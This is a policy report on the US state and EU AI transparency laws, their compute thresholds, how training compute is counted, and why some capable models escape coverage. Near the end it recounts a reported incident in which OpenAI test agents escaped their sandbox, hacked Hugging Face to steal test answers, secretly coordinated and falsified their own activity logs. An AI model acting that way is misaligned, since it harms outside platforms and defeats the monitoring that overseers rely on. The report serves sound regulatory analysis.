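# Gaps in the coverage of mandatory AI transparency laws

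## What the transparency laws require and how they decide who must report

Mandatory AI transparency laws require companies that build advanced AI models to disclose how they manage the models' risks, what their safety tests found and what has gone wrong. As of early December 2026, the United States and the European Union have four such regimes between them. California enacted the first US statute of this kind, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025, and the state rewrote it in March 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The European Union covers general-purpose AI models in one chapter of its much broader AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how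 companies can comply with that chapter.

The United States has no federal counterpart, so for now only state law requires developers there to produce these records. An executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. To decide which developers must report, the three state laws and the EU rules all start with the amount of computation used to build a model.

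### Training compute

The state laws and the EU set their thresholds by training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. The state threshold is 10^26 operations, and the EU threshold is a tenth of that, 10^25. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and in training almost all of these steps are multiplications and additions. To train a model, a computer runs it on a batch of examples, measures the error in its output, slightly adjusts its parameters to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that make up most of a modern AI model.

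A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would pass the EU threshold on the twelfth day and reach 10^26 in about 116 days.

The abbreviation causes confusion because engineers use a near-identical one for hardware speed. CSIS, for instance, expands "FLOPs" as operations per second. The threshold in the statutes is a total number of operations, so a slow computer can also reach 10^26 if it runs for long enough.

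The laws use compute to help decide who must report, although legislators are worried about what a model can do. SB 53's instructions for its own revision partly explain why. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a company can tell before training that a definition will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute works well for advance notice but less well for verification, because the developer holds the figures. It also doesn't measure danger directly. The European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out in *The EU AI Act* (2026).

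### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois share their core definitions almost word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those the developer uses for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

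The laws also share a narrow definition of catastrophic risk. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. California's statute requires both the casualty threshold and the listed conduct, but some summaries are looser, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which lists them as alternatives.

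SB 53 creates two public records and two confidential ones. Its enacted text appears in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, decides whether to release a model and protects unreleased model weights. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.

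For a company below the revenue line, that transparency report only has to give the company's web address, a way to get in touch, the model's release date, the languages and output types it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Only a large frontier developer must also report on risk, by summarizing its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

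The confidential records go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A large frontier developer must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee lists this change among the bill's amendments, along with one that limited some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm.

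That second amendment affects what people can learn from the incident reports. As enacted, theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer therefore does not have to report a theft alone if it injures nobody. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It requires no harm when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. From January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed.

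Many descriptions of New York's law concern a version that the state has since repealed. The original bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also prohibited the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations, as the Future of Privacy Forum recorded at the time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments removed the spending test and the prohibition, and set the maximum penalty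 at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now closely resembles SB 53 but is administered differently. It requires the same public framework and transparency report, and the same confidential incident report and internal-use summary. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having reason to believe so. The reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts every two years, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed. The office may consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so reporting could expand without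 a new statute. The clause on civil penalties names only large frontier developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no fine under that clause if they fail to.

Illinois keeps the same thresholds and four records, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which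 would make them easier to compare.

In all three states, a company may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

All three statutes let officials forward incident reports to other parts of government, but only New York's expressly lets them forward internal-use summaries too. A federal standard could one day replace part of the state reporting, because each law lets developers follow a federal rule instead if the state has designated it as equivalent. In California and New York this covers only incident reporting, while in Illinois it can extend to the framework and the audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). New York would still receive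 copies of incident reports sent to federal authorities. California's SB 53 does not require this, so the state could end up with fewer reports than it collects now.

### The EU rules

The AI Act sets obligations in two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The technical documentation is not public. Under the transparency chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), providers give relevant information to companies that build the model into their own products, and to the Commission's AI Office when it asks.

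The heavier duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model falls in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it current.

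Providers in this tier must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and secure the model against attack. The Act doesn't specify what form most of these measures should take, but the Code does. A company that signs the Code commits to giving the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the market, describing the risks it identified, its analysis and its mitigations. The deadline for reporting an incident is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

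A company that does not sign the Code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Whether or not a company signs, what regulators obtain under these duties is confidential under the provisions reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The public sees less than regulators do, but CSIS lists publishing a safety framework, even if only in redacted or summarized form, among the obligations common to all nine frameworks it compared, including the Code.

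According to the same comparison, the EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the state laws leave out.

| Regime | Compute threshold | Company-size test | What triggers reporting | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million of revenue for the framework, risk summaries and internal-use summaries; none for basic transparency reports and incident reports | Release; incident; internal use, by default every three months | Office of Emergency Services |
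| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | As in California; also applies to audits | As in California, plus a yearly audit and disclosure statement | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |
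| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10^25, or designation by the Commission | None | Reaching the threshold; placing on the market; serious incident | AI Office of the European Commission |

### The chain of tests

A record exists for a model only if the model meets every condition the law sets for that kind of record. These conditions concern place, model size, company size, release or use, and date.

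The New York law covers a model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in the state. The EU rules apply when a company makes a model available on the Union market, wherever the company has its offices. SB 53's definitions don't mention location. The laws measure model size by compute, but the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The state laws have no equivalent power. Company size affects who must report only under the state laws.

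Release has a technical meaning in each system. In the state laws, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. The EU equivalent is placing a model on the market, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains as first making it available by any route, from downloads to cloud services. Placing on the market can also include internal use that is essential to a product or service for others. The EU duties have applied since August 2025, and SB 53 is in force. The New York and Illinois laws start on January 1, 2027, with some Illinois duties starting a year later.

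Suppose that in 2028, when all four regimes are in effect, a company with $300 million of revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It uses the model in-house for five months and then sells access in the United States and Europe. During those five months, the company does not have to give the states a framework or an internal-use summary, because its revenue is below the threshold. It would have to tell them only about any critical safety incident. On release, it publishes the less detailed version of the transparency report. Separately, it must notify the EU and, if it has signed the Code, submit a full Model Report.

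If the company's revenue rose to $600 million, the framework, the internal-use summaries and the published risk assessments would all become mandatory for the same model. If the training compute were then reduced to 8 × 10^25 and the company had no larger model, state laws would no longer require any records, but the EU duties would not change.

### Assessors and coverage

Legislators wrote these laws partly to produce evidence. Policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act early on AI, and may leave society exposed if they wait. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an evidence dilemma and describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease it by generating more information about risks. The California legislature gave a related reason in the statute's findings: major developers already published safety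 frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

Assessors, the bodies that judge AI capabilities and risks for governments or the public, are best placed to use such evidence. They include the independent experts who write the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the science, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which CSIS reports tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies can decline such agreements, but a legal duty binds every company in its scope and applies the same trigger to each, which makes their records easier to compare.

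An assessor would want to know which powerful models exist, what tests their developers ran and with what results, how companies use models before release, and how often things go wrong. The laws make some of this public through the frameworks, the transparency reports, the redacted Illinois audits once they begin, and the yearly incident totals. The individual incident reports, the internal-use summaries and the full EU Model Reports stay with regulators, and the state laws give independent researchers no right to see them.

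Coverage is the share of relevant models, developers or activities on which a law requires a record, regardless of who has access to it. If 20 models are relevant to a question and a law requires records on 12 of them, it covers 60 percent of the models. If those 12 come from three of the ten relevant developers, it covers 30 percent of developers. A model must pass all of a law's tests to be covered, so adding a test can lower coverage or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

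## How training compute is counted against the legal thresholds

Developers, not regulators, calculate training compute. For a language model, one line of multiplication gives a good estimate.

### The basic formula

Developers split training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual approximation for a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses to process a given token) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two operations, multiplying the parameter by an input and adding the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once, but in large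 models this is usually a small share of the total.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, all of them active. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure.

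The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, but it sends each token through only a small part of the network, so only 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold and about 3 percent of California's. The two companies used similar amounts of text, so nearly all of the difference in compute comes from the number of active parameters. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give 6 × 10^25, which is well above the EU threshold.

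A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either approach. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Assuming the chips achieved half of that, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

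The hardware method is more useful for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts a task many times and the developer adjusts its parameters based on the results. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and the developer may discard many attempts without training the model on them. Multiplying parameters and tokens by six is therefore a poor estimate of this work, but the chips' running time still includes it.

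### What the EU counts

The AI Act's threshold is based on the "cumulative" computation used for training. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, lists pre-training (the long main run on a large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts. The European Commission says that, as a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It treats everything the provider does to a model after the main run starts as part of the same model's life, so the count doesn't restart with each new version.

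A provider that trains on synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model, must count the compute used to generate it unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes data the provider generated but discarded. In the European Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used for all 100. A provider that builds a model by merging the weights of existing ones must add up the compute that went into each. Merging two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations would produce a model with a count of at least 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold even though neither original is.

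Providers can leave out several other kinds of work:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing a model, including red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behavior)
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
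- training the parent model used in distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another, usually a larger one.

The exclusion for distillation can greatly reduce a model's compute count. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training data. If the parent has 200 billion active parameters, generating the data takes about 2 × 10^24 operations. The company then trains a smaller model on this data with another 5 × 10^24. The smaller model's count is 7 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, although training its parent took 20 times the threshold. This is one reason some leading models fall below the legal thresholds.

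The European Commission lets providers choose how to estimate training compute, as long as they document their assumptions and the result is, in their best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent. With that margin, a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that actually took 1.04 × 10^25. The margin matters only close to the threshold, and it would not move Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3 across it. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so training with less precise numbers to save time does not lower the count.

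### The 10^23 marker

The guidelines also use compute to decide whether a model belongs in the EU's lower tier, which covers all general-purpose models. The Act's definition refers to "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks, which are hard for a company to check. The European Commission therefore regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. For this marker, providers count only compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters, so they leave out compute used to generate synthetic data.

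The marker is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech exceeds the marker and produces text, but is not general-purpose if it does nothing else well. A model below the marker can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The Commission based the 10^23 figure on eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters each, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that the Commission's draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the draft relied partly on unrepresentative models, which academics and nonprofits had trained purely for research. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general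 purpose AI model or not*.

The European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission does not appear to have revised them in 2026, since its website still offered the July 2025 text in late August. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, April 28 and July 18. Both are probably mistakes, since the update describes the same 10^23 marker and July 18 is exactly a year after the original publication.

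### What the state laws count

According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the compute total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Like the EU guidelines, it prevents a company from staying below the threshold by dividing one model's training into stages. For example, if a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the main run and then 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model.

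The state definition has no rule on synthetic data, distillation or estimation error, so a developer could dispute a state attorney general's claim that generating training data is part of the training run. The definition counts both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU threshold counts only floating-point operations. This makes little difference now because developers train large models mostly with floating-point arithmetic.

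| Type of computation | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | US state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Included | Included |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded data | Included | No stated rule |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Excluded | No stated rule |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Excluded | No stated rule |
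| Evaluations and red-teaming | Excluded | No stated rule |
| Permitted estimation error | 30 percent | No stated rule |

Matters become more complicated when one company modifies another's model, and the EU has a separate rule for that.

### When a developer must tell the regulator

An EU provider may have to notify the European Commission before training begins. The Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before they start the main run, because by then they have planned it and set aside the hardware. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's life. A company that planned for 8 × 10^24 and later decided to add 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the total would cross the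 threshold.

The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. A provider that wants an exemption must include its evidence in the same filing, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its obligations continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a model safe enough to leave the tier. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and that standard rises as the leading models improve, so a model slightly above 10^25 has a better case now than it would have had in 2023. If the Commission often accepts such arguments, fewer models above the threshold will be subject to the heavier duties, even if the threshold in the Act stays the same.

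SB 53 also covers a developer from the start of training if the company intends to use more than 10^26 operations, but the company doesn't have to tell the state that training has started. The text in AGORA describes a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much compute, so it is unclear whether a partly trained model counts. A California official could therefore first learn of a model from the transparency report at its release, while the AI Office in Brussels might have known about it for months.

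### The EU's power to designate smaller models

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. According to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the criteria listed in an annex to the Act include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The law firm Paul, Weiss also lists the number of parameters and the training compute itself in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

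Several of these criteria concern a model's reach, which the compute threshold doesn't measure. A model with millions of European users could qualify even if its training used little compute. The heavier duties begin when the European Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the provider must wait at least six months before it can ask for a reassessment. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if the provider failed to notify the Commission about it. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the legal condition, and the provider may face a fine.

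As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model. Preparations have been slow. In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) presented six external studies on classifying models, including one on identifying high-impact capabilities and one on using a model's reach as a criterion. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a particular model held only its second regular meeting on November 23, 2026, as announced in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks to set aside that year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

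The state laws lack such a power. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general periodically update the definition of a foundation model, according to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) record. Legislators removed that power and excluded models below the compute threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis lists both changes among concessions to the bill's opponents. The enacted law encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models.

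### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The American figure dates from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then California legislators had adopted the general threshold and its wording.

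California legislators first used the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. That bill also required a minimum training cost of $100 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. It also covered models that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a new state body would have set the compute threshold. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the minimum cost, the separate fine-tuning threshold, and the new body's power to set the compute threshold.

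EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023, two months after the executive order. The leading public model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2.1 × 10^25 to train. The EU threshold was low enough to include the best models then available. The American threshold was ten times higher, almost five times GPT-4's training compute, and applied mainly to models that nobody had yet built.

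The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, MLex, 2025). The Commission's internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026. By April, it had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed some deadlines, but Mayer Brown's summary of them lists no change to the threshold.

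### Why legislators chose compute

Compute is a more practical trigger than the alternatives because a company can estimate how much it will use before training starts. It can only run benchmark tests once it has a working model, and it can only count users after release, so a law based on either would identify a dangerous model late. Training compute also reflects both model size and the amount of training data, so legislators don't need a separate limit for each.

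It also exempts most small developers automatically. Under the Commission's assumptions for an H100 chip running at half its peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $110 million, and reaching the EU threshold would cost about $11 million. Few startups or university groups can spend that much on one model. In SB 53's findings, as reproduced by AGORA, the California legislature wrote that it wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

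*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom California's governor asked for advice after the SB 1047 veto, called thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It recommended that policymakers have ways to replace a threshold's metric as well as update its number. SB 53's yearly review of its definitions partly meets this recommendation, but only the legislature can adopt the changes the review recommends.

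### Who checks the count

Developers usually don't publish their compute figures, but EU regulators have some means of checking them. Providers submit the figures in notifications sent through a confidential platform, described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and the AI Office can ask for more information. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

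The states receive less information. SB 53 does not require companies to include training compute in a framework, a transparency report or an incident report. If a company calculates that its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations, it has no duty to file anything, and the state never receives the calculation. An official who suspected an error would first have to find out that the model existed and then estimate its compute from outside the company.

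Outside estimates of training compute are often too rough to establish whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed were above 10^25 FLOP, but it rated its estimate as high-precision for only nine of them. It took the total directly from the developer's announcement for only one model, Inflection-2. It thought another 22 models were below the threshold but could not rule them out.

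When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI may estimate a language model's compute from its benchmark scores, based on how scores relate to compute in models for which both are known. It tested this method by hiding the known compute figures and trying to recover them, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. The uncertainty can matter just as much for the state laws. Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, or from half to twice the state threshold.

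## Why some of the most capable models fall below the thresholds

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some took much less, and the models below that threshold included ones that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement. Claude models are among the strongest available to the public, so some leading models fall outside the state laws' definition of a frontier model, even though legislators wrote it with such models in mind.

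McCandlish did not name the models, give a total for any of them or explain how Anthropic counted. The counting method matters for models near the 10^26 threshold, though little for those he placed far below it. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning in the total but has no rule on synthetic data, so a model might come to 9 × 10^25 on one reading and 1.1 × 10^26 on another. He also said that a threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic has favored since June, could bring more Claude models into scope. That suggests some of them fall between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU's heavier duties already apply.

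There are good reasons to believe him. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret from competitors, and McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure had a downside. A lower threshold would also probably affect Anthropic more than most developers. But the statement makes the company look good, and it had first sold shares to the public a few weeks earlier. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, although it can't see their figures.

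Two of the best models of their time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also probably below the state threshold before SB 53 became law. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of the largest known models put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic made similar comments about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from which Epoch AI inferred a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

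Under SB 53, a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a frontier model, regardless of who built it or what it can do. Its developer may still need a framework if the company has enough revenue and another model above the threshold, but the transparency report, internal-use summary and incident report cover only frontier models. If a large developer releases ten models in a year and three exceed 10^26 operations, the law requires transparency reports for only those three, and the other seven could include the most capable one. McCandlish used the word "most", so at least one Claude model may be above the threshold, in which case Anthropic would still need a framework.

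The threshold now seems to miss the statute's own goal. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes so that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The first review is due by January 1, 2027. The department stopped taking public comments for it on June 1, 2026, six months before McCandlish spoke.

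### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 test for a gap in incident reporting. His example was an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment), reached the open internet and hacked the site. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives Bloomberg's figure of three models. Each model can run as many separate agents at once, and there were far more agents than models.

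METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and found that agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Pho (2026) reported the findings in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI employees described the same coordination at a security conference in August, according to Fortune (2026). The agents had been breaking out for months before the attack, according to The Next Web.

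California learned of all this because OpenAI chose to disclose it. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, and those did not trigger the law either.

McCandlish cited a recent California review to support the claim that compute was the reason. He most likely meant *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency published on November 18. Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned it in September through *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that worked together to defeat security protocols. The agency consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

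*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the announcement of the review, describes dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Companies were also moving toward using AI to build its own successors. Without stricter checks, according to the announcement, incidents could become more frequent and people could lose sight of how the technology is developing. In response, the agency recommends several measures, including expanded incident reporting.

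Compute may not be the only reason SB 53 did not cover the attack. An event is a critical safety incident only if it involves a frontier model and fits one of four categories. OpenAI's models are not frontier models if they took less than 10^26 operations to train, but even if they took more, the attack might not fit any of the categories. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that three of the four do not apply because they require death, injury or catastrophic harm.

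The fourth category is deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Falsified logs look like deception aimed at monitoring. The agents were taking a test at the time, but it was a test of hacking skill and not obviously designed to provoke deception. It is harder to say whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. LawAI thinks the breach may meet one or more of these conditions but finds it much less clear that it meets the whole definition.

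Snow's "threshold" could refer to either compute or harm, so a lower compute threshold might not have made the attack reportable. More facts may emerge in court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

### How many models exceed each threshold

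Outside counts also suggest that few models reach the state threshold. Epoch AI's May 2026 data, as cited by CSIS, showed three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Roughly five in six models above the EU threshold were therefore below the state threshold.

The total of about 18 is surprising because Epoch AI's own list from mid-2025 had 33 models above 10^25. Models can't lose training compute, so the two counts must follow different rules. Several choices can change the total:

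- **Models without a figure.** Epoch AI gave no compute estimate for eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It included them because of their performance and their developers' hardware.
- **Rough estimates.** Epoch AI rated only nine of its figures as high-precision, so a count that accepts only firm estimates would be much shorter.
- **Notability.** Some of Epoch AI's counts include only models that are highly cited, widely used, expensive, historically significant or state of the art. In 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable.
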